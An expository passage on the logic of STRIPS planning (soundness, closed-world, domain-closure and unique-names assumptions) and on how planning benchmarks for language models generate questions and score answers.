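Lifschitz proved that if the starting collection and all the actions meet these conditions, then in any plan the program accepts, each action is possible in the world when it is reached, and every formula in the program's final collection is true in the final state.

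The proof takes the plan one action at a time. Suppose that every formula in the current collection is true, and that every compound formula in it is true in all states. The program accepts the next action only if its preconditions follow from the collection, so the preconditions are true and the action is possible. Now take any formula in the new collection. If the program has just added it, it is true by the condition on add lists. If it is an old atom, it was true and the program didn't delete it, so it is still true. If it is an old compound formula, it is true in every state. The new collection therefore meets the same two assumptions, and the argument repeats until the plan ends.

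"C is on A or C is on B" violates the last condition in the table because it is false whenever C is on the table or in the hand. The rule that a clear block has nothing on it meets that condition, so a world model can safely include such general laws.

The condition about undeleted atoms fails if a writer or a program omits a deletion. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, give an example from a Blocksworld without a hand, where unstacking a block puts it straight on the table. If the program adds the new atoms but does not delete the old one, the resulting state has block d both on the table and on block f, and f is also listed as clear.

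If the state and the add lists contain only atoms, the two conditions on compound formulas do not apply. The remaining four require the writer to have described the world correctly. For a robot in a real room, that is a question of fact, and Shakey's actions often had results that its lists did not predict. In a test there is no world apart from the file, so we can take f to be the update rule itself, and the four conditions hold automatically. This is close to circular, but it is what a test needs, because an answer can be wrong only about the file.

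Soundness in this sense guarantees only that the atoms in the set are true. A program that deleted every atom at every step would satisfy the condition about undeleted atoms, because there would be none, and the resulting empty set would contain no false atoms. If a missing atom counts as false, we also need to know that the missing atoms really are false, and Lifschitz's conditions do not guarantee that.

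### A proof that a computer has checked

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) formalized the semantics of a part of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL and proved a version of Lifschitz's theorem for it. This part covers STRIPS together with types, constants, action costs, and preconditions that use "not", "or" and "equals". Since a precondition may require an atom to be false, they added two soundness conditions: a false atom that is not on the add list stays false, and an atom that is only on the delete list becomes false. With these conditions, a description that deletes too much no longer counts as sound.

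Their restatement of the theorem, in a file named *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, takes any action as the program defines it and uses the update rule to build a corresponding function on states. They then prove that the action and the function match whenever the action is well-formed, which here means that it uses only declared predicates and objects of the right types. So if the checker's definition accepts a plan made of such actions, the plan can be run from the starting state, and the resulting state agrees with the program's set on every atom, present or absent.

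Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that if a state contains only atoms, checking a formula directly against the set of atoms gives the same answer as proving the formula from that set together with the negations of all the missing atoms. A program can therefore skip the proofs that took up most of the original planner's running time for such states.

Plan checkers need this sort of care. The checker that many planning researchers use is VAL, a C++ program. Patrik Haslum wrote another, INVAL, in the language Common Lisp, keeping it close to the published definitions. Abdulaziz and Lammich found bugs in both. VAL accepted some faulty plans as valid. On certain correct inputs VAL crashed and INVAL never finished. They also compared how many lines each system needs to define the basic notions, and caution that the numbers are only a rough guide because the systems support different features:

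| Notion | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Whether an action is applicable | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Whether a ground action is well-formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Whether a plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

Some of the Isabelle definitions can't run as a program, so Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a second, faster version that can and proved that it always gives the same verdict as the definitions. Isabelle then turned this version into a checker that is much faster than INVAL and about as fast as VAL. As Abdulaziz and Lammich acknowledge, readers still have to judge for themselves whether the definitions capture what PDDL means. But reading 50 lines is easier than reading a large C++ program, and the proof ensures that optimizations don't change the meaning.

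The proof doesn't protect a test against a bad domain file, since a verified checker applies a misprinted schema exactly as written. It also covers only plans that someone has already found. If a planner reports that a problem has no five-step plan, there is no plan to check, so we have to trust the planner. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified a method that encodes the search for a plan as a logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver. They used it as a reference to test a leading planner of the same type, and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length. Mistakes like these can carry over into a test that asks for the shortest plan or whether any plan exists.

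### STRIPS as a way of updating a database

Lifschitz's theorem establishes when the STRIPS procedure is sound, but still treats it as an external operation on formulas. Lin and Reiter (1995), in *How to Progress a Database II*, thought this left the main question open. In their view, it had never been clear what adding and deleting formulas means as a statement about the world, especially when the formulas leave some things undecided.

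Lin and Reiter began with a description in the situation calculus, including axioms for actions and their effects, and treated the facts about the starting situation as a database. An action makes that database out of date, and progression replaces it with a new one that describes the situation after the action. They treated STRIPS as a mechanism for computing this new database, and specified two versions of STRIPS in this way. The axioms give a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the STRIPS procedure.

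With a complete set of atoms, progression is simple. To progress the starting state through unstack(C,A), a program can evaluate the successor state axiom for each of the 16 atoms. C was on A, but unstack(C,A) removes it, so on(C,A) is now false. B was on the table and the action wasn't pick-up(B), so ontable(B) is still true. The 16 checks give the same state as the add and delete lists. *Scaling up Reasoning About Actions Using Relational Database Technology* describes how, when the information about the starting situation is complete, ordinary database software can store the state, apply the actions as updates and answer the questions as queries.

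The problem gets harder when the starting information is incomplete. Suppose that A and B are on the table, the hand is empty, and C is on one of the two blocks, but the robot doesn't know which. The statement "C is on A or C is on B", which was redundant before, is now the best information the robot has. If C is on A, the robot can lift C off A or pick up B. If C is on B, it can lift C off B or pick up A. No action appears in both cases, so a planner that must prove an action's preconditions can't make any move, even though two moves are possible in each case.

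If a fourth block, D, lies clear on the table, picking it up is possible in both cases. Afterwards it is still true that C is on A or C is on B, so the program has to keep that formula. After unstack(C,A) in the earlier example, the program had to drop the same formula. Keeping compound formulas by default therefore leaves false ones in the description, and dropping them by default loses information. The program has to work out what each action does to the formula.

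An action can sometimes settle a fact that the state description left open. Suppose C is on either A or B, and the description doesn't specify which. The STRIPS+ action unstack(C), which lifts C off whatever it is on, is possible in both cases. Afterwards the hand holds C, and A and B are both clear. To conclude that A is clear, a program has to reason by cases: if C was on A, lifting it exposed A, and if C was on B, A was already clear. A STRIPS update can't reach this conclusion, because it only deletes some atoms and adds others.

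Incomplete information also gives a program far more to represent. Three blocks and a hand have 22 physically possible states, so a program with complete information only has to represent which one is the current state. A program with incomplete information has to keep track of the set of states that are still possible, which can be any of the 4,194,303 nonempty subsets of the 22. Researchers are still working on planning with incomplete information. Soutchanski (2026), in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*, looks at problems where actions also create and destroy objects, and finds them "particularly challenging when knowledge is incomplete".

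## What is not listed is false, and different names mean different things

At the start of the three-block example, two blocks are on the table. That answer seems to come straight from the list of true atoms, which includes ontable(A) and ontable(B). But the six atoms on the list don't rule out that C is on the table too, that somebody left a fourth block there without mentioning it, or that A and B are two names for one block. To get "two", we have to make three assumptions:

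- Closed world: any atom missing from the list is false.
- Domain closure: the named objects are all the objects there are.
- Unique names: different names refer to different objects.

Planners make all three assumptions automatically. People reading English make them only some of the time, which causes trouble when somebody turns a STRIPS problem into a question for a language model.

### Closed world

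The starting state contains 6 of the 16 atoms. The ten missing ones are on(A,B), on(A,C), on(B,A), on(B,C), on(C,B), ontable(C), clear(A), holding(A), holding(B) and holding(C). The closed-world assumption makes all ten false, so the six listed atoms describe exactly one state. Without that assumption, each of the ten could be true or false, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 ways to complete the state. The list would then not determine whether A is clear or whether the hand can pick it up.

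Someone who knows how blocks behave doesn't need the closed-world assumption here. Only one of the 22 physically possible states contains all six listed atoms, since C can't be on A and also on the table, and A can't be clear with C on it. But the domain file doesn't contain this knowledge. If the domain is unfamiliar or its names are meaningless strings, a solver has to rely on the assumption alone.

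Raymond Reiter named the closed world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a 1977 workshop paper published in a book the next year. He gives the example of an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. Another example is a database that lists four teachers, three students and who teaches whom. Two teachers teach student B, so the natural answer to "Who does not teach B?" is the other two. Under ordinary logic, the query returns no names, because the database doesn't state that anybody does not teach B.

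We could add the negative statements by hand. The teaching database would need 8 of them to go with its 4 positive facts. Blocksworld with 500 blocks has 251,001 atoms, of which at most 1,001 can be true at once, so a full description would need at least 250,000 negative statements. Reiter's solution was to leave them out and treat them as if they were there:

```
closed DB = DB ∪ { ¬p : p is an atom that does not follow from DB }
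```

DB is the database and ¬ means "not". If the database is only a list of atoms, then "does not follow from DB" means "is not on the list".

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction when the database contains an "or". Suppose the database contains "C is on A or C is on B" and nothing else about C. We can't prove either half, so the closed database also contains "C is not on A" and "C is not on B", which together contradict the original statement. The closed-world assumption therefore can't represent the knowledge of a robot that knows C is on one of the two blocks but not which one.

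A plain list of atoms can't produce this contradiction, because every statement in the closed database is true in the world where the listed atoms are true and all others are false. Reiter proved more generally that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when we close it. In a Horn database, each statement, written as parts joined by "or", has at most one part without a "not". For example, "if x is on y, then x is above y" is a Horn statement because it means "x is not on y, or x is above y".

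The rule that every block is on the table, on another block or in the hand is not a Horn statement, and the closed-world assumption can contradict it. If a writer forgets to list on(C,A), for example, the assumption implies that C is nowhere. A database that includes the rule then contains a contradiction, which exposes the mistake. A STRIPS file normally has no such rule, so a planner accepts a block that is nowhere.

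Closing the world also makes questions easier to answer. Reiter describes a database of four people, each in one of two cities, that gives the city for only two of them. In an open world, the best answer for each of the others is "one city or the other". Reiter proved that such answers never arise in a closed world, and that a program can answer a compound question that doesn't use "every" or "some" by looking up single atoms and combining the results. This doesn't work in an open world. If we know only that C is on A or B, we can answer yes to "Is C on A or B?", but we can't answer "Is C on A?" or "Is C on B?"

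### Where a planner needs the closed world

In plain STRIPS, preconditions and goals only require atoms to be present, so extra true atoms can't make them fail. The six-step plan for the three blocks therefore works from all 1,024 completions of the starting state, including the physically impossible ones. Abdulaziz and Lammich prove in Isabelle/HOL that a formula with no "not", implication or equality test follows from the closed list exactly when it follows from the list as it stands.

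A solver needs the closed-world assumption to rule things out. Without it, we can't say that pick-up(A) is impossible at the start, because clear(A) might be true. We also can't say that six steps is the shortest plan, because on(A,B) and on(B,C) are both already true in 256 of the 1,024 completions, so the goal holds before any action. A test that only asks models to confirm valid plans doesn't need the assumption, but one that also asks which actions are impossible or which facts are false does.

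*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) uses questions of this type to find out how an agent has changed after an update. In its example, a rover that could once collect rock samples with a half-charged battery now needs a full one. The starting state has three atoms: the rover has its rock-analysis equipment, its battery is half charged, and it is at the right place. The question is what happens if the rover tries to collect a sample. The atom for a full battery isn't listed, so it is false, and the updated rover can't collect the sample, which reveals the new precondition. If unlisted atoms were unknown instead of false, the three atoms would not settle whether the battery was full, and the question would have no single right answer.

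According to the 1998 PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues, every atom that the initial state does not list is false unless the domain declares the requirement :open-world. The manual defines "not" to match, so "not p" succeeds exactly when the attempt to establish p fails. A domain can request the ordinary logical "not" with another requirement, :true-negation, but planning.wiki, an online guide to PDDL, rates planners' support for both requirements as "Poor/None".

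Many planners accept negative preconditions, which require an atom to be false. Even checking a plan that uses them requires the closed-world assumption. If pick-up(x) required "not holding(B)", the planner could apply it at the start only by treating the unlisted atom holding(B) as false. Listing false atoms in the initial state has the same effect as leaving them out. Abdulaziz and Lammich note that the PDDL grammar allows negated facts there but call them "meaningless" under the closed-world assumption.

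### Domain closure

After step 2 of the six-step plan, all three blocks are on the table and clear. "Is every block clear?" should have the answer yes, and the state does contain clear(A), clear(B) and clear(C). But this settles the question only if there are no other blocks. The domain closure axiom for this example is:

```
∀x ( x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C )
```

In words, everything is A, B or C. *Relational Theories*, which follows a 1984 paper by Reiter, gives the general form, in which the "or" covers every name in the database.

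The closed-world assumption doesn't replace this axiom, because Reiter's 1977 definition adds only negations of atoms we can write down. The fourth block has no name, so there is no atom such as ontable(D) to negate. In the teaching example, Reiter fixed the set of teachers in advance, which is why "the other two" is the whole answer.

With domain closure, a program can test a claim about "every block" or "no block" by checking each name on the list. A Blocksworld file could drop the predicate handempty and instead have pick-up(x) require that the hand hold no block. A planner would look for holding(A), holding(B) and holding(C) in the initial state and find none of them. It needs the closed-world assumption to count each one as false, and domain closure to establish that these three checks are enough.

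Questions about possible actions also depend on the assumption. Only two actions are possible at the start, picking up B and lifting C off A, but this would be false if there were another clear block on the table. Any count of the blocks, or of the actions a planner has to consider, would also be wrong.

In PDDL, the list of objects in the problem file serves as the domain closure axiom. STRIPS actions can't create or destroy objects, so a list that is complete at the start stays complete throughout the plan. The 1998 manual lets a writer leave an object out of the list if its type is clear from the initial state, but the planner still has to find its name somewhere in the file. Abdulaziz and Lammich's checker enforces domain closure by checking names, and it rejects any plan that contains an action on an object the problem does not declare.

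### Unique names

The state after step 2 also shows why we need the rule that different names mean different things. Each block is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty. Every atom listed for this state would also be true if there were only one block with three names. Without the rule, the answer to "How many blocks are on the table?" could be one, two or three.

The unique-names axioms for three blocks are A ≠ B, A ≠ C and B ≠ C. For n names we need one inequality per pair, or n(n−1)/2 in total. Without these axioms, we would have to consider every way of sorting the names into groups that refer to the same object. For three names there are five ways: all different, only A and B the same, only A and C the same, only B and C the same, or all the same.

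| Number of names | Inequalities needed | Ways to assign the names to objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 52 |
| 8 | 28 | 4,140 |

The closed-world assumption depends on these inequalities. In *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (1983), Reiter writes the closed world as one "exactly when" statement for each predicate. For the table at the start of the three-block example, it would be:

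```
∀x ( ontable(x) ↔ x = A ∨ x = B )
```

To conclude from this that C is not on the table, a program needs the fact that C is neither A nor B. The online textbook page *Complete Knowledge Assumption* (artint.info) makes the same argument with an example about students. If Mary, John and Ying are the only students, then Kim isn't one, but only if "Kim" is not another name for one of them.

These two ingredients are enough to answer questions about a single atom. *Intelligent Retrieval from a Database, Part 4* (2011), a page of UT Austin course notes, describes a family database with four people. The "exactly when" statements and the six inequalities together settle every question of the form "Is this person male?" or "Is this person that one's parent?", with no domain closure axiom. Only questions about everybody need that axiom.

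### McCarthy's version of STRIPS

John McCarthy wrote the unique-names axioms out in full in the 1985 note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*. The note describes STRIPS with a single axiom, so we can see exactly where a proof uses each inequality. McCarthy's notation db(p,s) means that the atom p is in the database for situation s. With "act" standing for any action, the axiom is:

```
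db(p, result(act,s)) ≡ if ¬precondition(act,s) then db(p,s)
                       else ( db(p,s) ∧ ¬deleted(p,act,s) ) ∨ add(p,act,s)
```

This is the usual update rule, with the convention that an impossible action changes nothing. It has much the same form as Reiter's later successor state axioms, except that those describe what is true in the world rather than what is in the database.

McCarthy's example has four blocks, a, b, c and d, and treats the table as a fifth object, Table. The only kind of atom is on(x,y), and the only kind of action is move(x,y), which puts x on y. The rules for deleting and adding are:

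```
deleted(on(w,z), move(x,y), s) ≡ w = x ∧ z ≠ y
add(on(w,z), move(x,y), s)     ≡ w = x ∧ z = y
```

Moving x to y deletes any atom that puts x somewhere other than y, and adds on(x,y). The move is possible if x is not the table, x and y are different, nothing is on x, and y is the table or has nothing on it.

At the start a is on b, b is on c, and c and d are on the table. McCarthy's plan turns this into a tower of four in five moves, beginning with move(a,Table). To work out the result of that first move, a program has to prove the following:

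| Step in the proof | Inequalities it uses |
|---|---|
| The move is possible | a ≠ b, a ≠ c, a ≠ Table |
| The move deletes on(a,b) | b ≠ Table |
| The move leaves on(b,c) in place | a ≠ b |
| The move leaves on(c,Table) and on(d,Table) in place | none |
| The move adds on(a,Table) | none |

When the delete rule is applied to on(a,b), w and x are both a, z is b and y is Table. The first condition, w = x, holds because a = a. The second, z ≠ y, becomes b ≠ Table. Without the fact that b ≠ Table, the program can't prove either that the move deletes on(a,b) or that the atom stays. If "b" were another name for the table, a would only be moving from one spot on the table to another, and on(a,b) would still be true. The next move in the plan, move(b,Table), requires that nothing be on b. The program can't show that, so the proof fails.

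McCarthy's axioms include all ten inequalities, from a ≠ b to d ≠ Table. The 2002 typeset version of *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* shortens them to UNA(a, b, c, d, Table). A fact holds at the start exactly when it is on the list of starting facts, so the closed-world assumption is built in.

### Names and equality in PDDL

A PDDL writer doesn't list inequalities because a planner compares names as strings. When the planner applies unstack(C,A), it deletes clear(C) and leaves clear(B). If B and C named the same block, that block would now be both in the hand and clear.

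PDDL relies on the unique-names assumption when an action tests whether two objects are the same. In an example from the 1998 manual, the action for moving a briefcase from place m to place l has the precondition (not (= ?m ?l)), which rules out moving it to where it already is. The same test would rule out stack(A,A) and roll(p,p), the robot move whose result depends on whether a program deletes or adds first. But the test only compares names, so if a writer calls one room both "office" and "room2", a planner can still move the briefcase from the office to room2.

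Abdulaziz and Lammich make this explicit in *Theory PDDL_STRIPS_Semantics*, the Isabelle file that defines what a state means. An object in their definition is simply its name, and a problem is badly formed if it declares the same name twice. To decide whether a formula holds, they close the list of atoms by adding three sets of statements:

- the negation of every atom that is missing from the list
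- a = a for every object
- a ≠ b for every pair of objects with different names

The unique-names axioms are part of the definition of truth in a state. An action can't change them, since its add and delete lists may contain only ordinary atoms such as on(A,B). In the soundness proof, the corresponding conditions are that equalities and inequalities stay the same after every action.

### The same world in ordinary English

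A natural description of the starting state is "Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table." Most readers will assume that the robot's hand is empty, although the sentence doesn't mention a hand, and will probably also assume that nothing is on C. So a reader may treat an unmentioned fact as true if it is normally true. Other unmentioned facts stay open. For example, if a friend says there is milk in the fridge, we don't conclude that there are no eggs.

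Translating the sentence into PDDL word for word gives on(C,A), ontable(A) and ontable(B). The closed-world assumption then makes handempty false. Every Blocksworld action requires either handempty or a holding atom, and this state has neither, so no action is possible and the problem has no solution.

People who use language models to translate English into PDDL have to guard against omitted facts. The prompt in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tells the model to include facts that the description only implies, such as the robot arm being empty. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model looks for initial facts whose absence stops a planner from finding a solution. Its prompt also mentions two-way connections. In English, "room 1 is connected to room 2" works in both directions, but in PDDL connected(room1,room2)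 without connected(room2,room1) can make a one-way corridor. The prompt allows only additions that must be true given the specification. Without that limit, the model could make almost any problem solvable by adding atoms.

English also refers to things by description. Suppose we add "the red block is clear" to the three-block example. The red block may be B, C, or a fourth block, but it can't be A, because C is on A. In a similar example from artint.info's *Equality*, we may not know whether the same person made the 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. deliveries.

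Reiter's 1983 paper formalizes this case. A database records that some unknown supplier provides a certain part. Reiter gives the unknown supplier a new name, w, and adds no inequalities for it, so w may be A or B, the known suppliers, or somebody else. The program can no longer prove that A does not supply the part, which is right, because A might be w. Similarly, a program that used R for "the red block" without any inequalities could not prove that R and C are different. A STRIPS planner would treat R as a separate object from the start. If the hand lifted C, the planner would leave clear(R) on its list, which would be wrong if the red block was C.

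To be fair, then, a prompt has to spell out what a planner takes for granted. For the three-block problem it could read:

> There is a table, a robot hand that can hold one block at a time, and exactly three blocks, A, B and C. A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear, and the hand is empty. Any other statement about which block is where, which blocks are clear, or what the hand is holding is false.

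The words "exactly three blocks, A, B and C" establish both domain closure and unique names, since three names can't account for three blocks if two of them refer to the same one. If the prompt mentions colors, it should attach them to the names, as in "block C is red". The prompt also needs the rules for each action and the convention for handling impossible actions.

Stating the closed-world rule doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this with 320 short scenarios about matters such as hospital access and software deployment. In one, a service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, and the facts don't mention approval. The question is whether Service F may go into production.

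Each scenario came with three versions of the rule for missing facts, while the facts and the question stayed the same. Under the open-world version, the answer about Service F is "unknown". Under the closed-world version, it is "false". Under the third version, a missing fact is false only if its predicate is on a list of complete predicates. The prompts stated the rule plainly and added that a missing fact can be false even if no explicit negative fact is given.

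Across the six models, accuracy ranged from about 69% to almost 100% under the closed-world rule, and from 87% to 100% under the open-world rule. For 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on the version, and Belardinelli and colleagues counted how often a model got all three versions right:

| Model | All questions correct (%) | All three versions right, where the answer changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
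| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 |

The first column overstates how well most of the models reason, since a fixed strategy that ignores the stated rule can score 70% or even 90% on it while getting none of the 192 scenarios completely right. The typical mistake was to answer "unknown" when the listed predicates made the answer "false". When the task was to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, five of the six models asked for more information in over 20% of the cases where the rule already justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout did so in about 46%.

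Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear. The study did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its questions are written from templates, so it doesn't show how models handle loosely written English. Its hardest version is harder than STRIPS, because STRIPS applies the closed-world assumption to every predicate.

A model can track every action correctly and still give a wrong answer about an unlisted atom because it reads "not listed" as "unknown". With three blocks, a tester can distinguish this error from a mistake in tracking actions by asking the same questions again with the ten false atoms written out. If the errors disappear, the model was having trouble with the closed-world rule and not with the effects of the actions.

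## How questions are generated and scored in a deterministic, noise-free world

A STRIPS action always succeeds and has only one possible outcome. The starting state and the sequence of actions therefore determine the final state, which we can compute by applying the update rule once per action.

Because the world is deterministic and noise-free, a program can calculate the right answers. It can also produce new questions whenever the old ones may have leaked into a model's training data. A tester can make the questions harder by adding objects or lengthening the sequence of actions. If a model writes down the state after every action, a program can find the first step it got wrong.

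Suppose a model works through the six-step plan for the three blocks and, after lifting C at step 1, wrongly keeps clear(C) in its state, even though a block in the hand is not clear. Step 2 puts C on the table, which makes clear(C) true anyway, so the rest of the model's states are correct. A test that looks only at the final state would miss the mistake, but a comparison after every step would catch it.

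### From a domain file to a question

*ACPBench* asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about 13 domains. The same IBM team later wrote open-ended versions for *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Both sets of questions come from roughly the same pipeline.

The team first chose the domains. The simplest is Swap, which they wrote themselves. It has one predicate and one action schema, which lets agents trade items. The largest, a household world called Alfworld, has 34 predicates and 19 schemas. For each domain they collected 25 problem files of different sizes, mostly from public instance generators.

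To get sequences of actions, they next ran planners to find many plans for each problem, aiming for 1,000, and recorded the states along those plans. They then made random moves from each of these states to reach others. Without the random moves, the questions would cover only states that arise on the way to a goal. The shortest plan for the three blocks, for example, passes through only 7 of the 22 possible states.

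A program then applies the update rule, picks some of the states and works out a question and its answer for each. Templates turn the atoms and actions into English, for example "the ferry is at l0, with the car c2 on board". The team tried using a language model to write the templates but found the results unreliable, so five researchers wrote them.

Kokel and colleagues save the PDDL files with every open-ended question, so anyone can recompute an answer that looks wrong. The pipeline could produce any number of questions, but the team kept 10 for each combination of domain and question type, or 1,040 in all.

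Researchers can also use the generators to make harder tests. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans have over 1,000 steps. An older, widely used set stops at 5 blocks and 16 steps. A model can't solve new problems by repeating a memorized plan, though it may still have read about good strategies for Blocksworld.

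### What the questions ask

The table shows six types of question, with the right answers for the three blocks. All the questions except plan validation are about the starting state.

| Type | Question | Right answer | How a program finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | pick-up(B) and unstack(C,A) | Check the preconditions of every ground action |
| Progression | What does unstack(C,A) change? | It adds holding(C) and clear(A), and deletes on(C,A), clear(C) and handempty | Apply the update rule once |
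| Plan validation | What is the first impossible action in unstack(C,A), pick-up(B), stack(B,C)? | pick-up(B) | Carry out the actions in order until one fails |
| Reachability | Which atom can never become true? | None | Search for a plan that makes the atom true |
| Landmark | Which atom must become true in every plan, apart from those in the start or the goal? | Any of holding(A), holding(B), holding(C), clear(A) and ontable(C) | Search for a plan that avoids the atom |
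| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | unstack(C,A) | Compare the lengths of the shortest plans before and after the action |

The first three types take little computation. For applicability, a program checks at most three preconditions for each of the 18 ground actions. A computer can quickly check even the 500,000 ground actions for 500 blocks. Progression takes a single update, and validation takes one update for each action in the sequence.

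To make a validation question, Kokel and colleagues take a valid plan, replace one action with an impossible one and store its position. *ACPBench* also includes sequences in which every action is possible but the goal doesn't hold at the end. To make these, they replace the last part of a valid plan with random moves.

The other three types require a search. For reachability, we can often avoid the full search by ignoring deletions. True atoms then only accumulate, so a program soon reaches a point where no action adds a new one. Any atom still missing can never become true in the real problem either, because deletions only make preconditions harder to satisfy.

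For the three blocks, this simplified calculation goes as follows:

| Round | Atoms added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 |
| 1 | holding(B), holding(C), clear(A) | 9 |
| 2 | holding(A), ontable(C), on(B,A), on(B,C), on(C,B) | 14 |
| 3 | on(A,B), on(A,C) | 16 |

All 16 atoms appear, and all 16 are reachable. But the method can also let through unreachable atoms. If we allow on(A,A) as a seventeenth atom, it appears in round 3, because holding(A) and clear(A) are both on the list by then and nothing has deleted clear(A). In the real problem, those two atoms are never true together. To catch such cases, *ACPBench* also looks for pairs of atoms that cannot both be true.

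The right answer to the reachability question depends on whether on(A,A) counts as an atom, so a fair question has to specify this. If it does count, on(A,A) is a correct answer; otherwise, the answer is "None".

When these shortcuts don't show whether an atom is reachable, a program can make the atom the goal of a new planning problem and run a planner. If the planner finds a plan, the atom is reachable. Kokel and colleagues use this method to grade unexpected answers. They write a reachability question only for states where they already know at least one unreachable atom or know that there are none. This keeps the labels (the stored correct answers) reliable, but it may also leave out some of the hardest states. They handle the question of which action can never become possible in the same way, with the action's preconditions as the goal.

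To test whether holding(B) is a landmark, a program adds an extra atom that is true at the start and is also part of the goal, then changes every action that adds holding(B) so that it also deletes the extra atom. A plan for this altered problem has to reach the goal without the hand ever holding B. No such plan exists, because B has to end up on C, so holding(B) is a landmark. An atom is not a landmark if even one plan never makes it true, as with on(C,B) in the six-step plan.

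For the next-action question, a program needs the length of the shortest plan from the current state and from the state after the action. The shortest plan from the start has six steps. After unstack(C,A) it has five, so that action is correct. After pick-up(B) it has seven, because the hand has to put B down before it can unstack C.

Language models' results also fall roughly into these two groups. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted several statistical models to the answers of 11 language models on the 1,040 questions. Two separate abilities explained the answers better than one. Applicability, progression and validation depended mostly on the first ability, and reachability and landmarks on the second. An average over all the questions can therefore hide a weakness in one of the groups.

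### Checking a plan and finding one

A program can check a plan in one pass. For the six-step plan, it looks up 14 preconditions, changes 27 atoms and then looks up the two goal atoms. The usual tool is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Entrants in one of the early planning competitions produced over 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand.

Deciding whether a plan exists is much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long that takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and researchers generally assume that no fast method solves all their instances.

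Bylander stays within the memory limit by splitting the plan in half. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. With 16 atoms there are 65,536 states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 65,535 steps. After about 16 halvings, only single steps remain. The program stores only a few states for each halving, but it may have to try a huge number of combinations.

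The difficulty comes partly from the length of the plans. For example, a problem might start with a row of 20 switches, all off, and the goal of turning them all on. Switch 1 can be turned on at any time. Every other switch can be turned on only when all the switches before it are on, and turning it on turns those switches off. The switches work like a binary counter, so turning on all 20 takes 1,048,575 steps. The domain needs only 20 ground actions and 40 atoms (one for "on" and one for "off" for each switch). Checking the plan takes a single pass through all of its steps.

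Bylander showed that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. That result is about the worst cases over all possible domains, and individual domains can be easy. In Blocksworld, we can always put every block on the table and then build the towers we want, so a plan exists for every physically possible goal. But finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every instance.

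Some labels for reachability, landmarks and next actions depend on a planner's search, which limits how far we can trust them. When a planner reports that no plan exists, or no shorter one, there is generally no short proof to check, and Abdulaziz and Kurz found that such reports can be false. Labels for applicability, progression and validation don't depend on a planner's search.

### Many plans can be right

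The three-block problem has exactly one valid plan with six steps and ten with eight. It has none with seven, because every action either fills or empties the hand, and the hand is empty both at the start and at the goal. One of the eight-step plans picks up B and puts it down again before following the six-step plan, and another stacks C on B before putting C on the table. Since any move can be undone, there is no limit to the length of a valid plan.

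Larger problems often have more than one shortest plan. If two trucks have to deliver two packages, it usually doesn't matter which truck moves first. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the validator VAL and accepted any that was valid, whatever its length.

A valid plan can be a wrong answer if the question asks for something more. In one question type from Kokel and colleagues, the model must shorten a plan by removing one or two unnecessary actions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B sometimes wrote a different valid plan that was shorter than the original. These answers scored zero because the question tested whether the model could spot the unnecessary actions.

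### What a score is worth

The action stack(A,B) at the end of the six-step plan changes 5 of the 16 atoms. A program that just copies the old state gets the other 11 right, so it scores 69% if we mark the answer atom by atom. If we require the whole state to be right, it scores 0%. The gap grows with the number of blocks, because stacking one block on another always changes five atoms:

| Blocks | Atoms | Copying the old state, marked atom by atom (%) | Copying the old state, whole state must match (%) |
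|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 68.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | 86.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 121 | 95.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 10,201 | 99.95 | 0 |

Answering "false" for every atom in the three-block case also gets 11 of the 16 right, because the final state has five true atoms.

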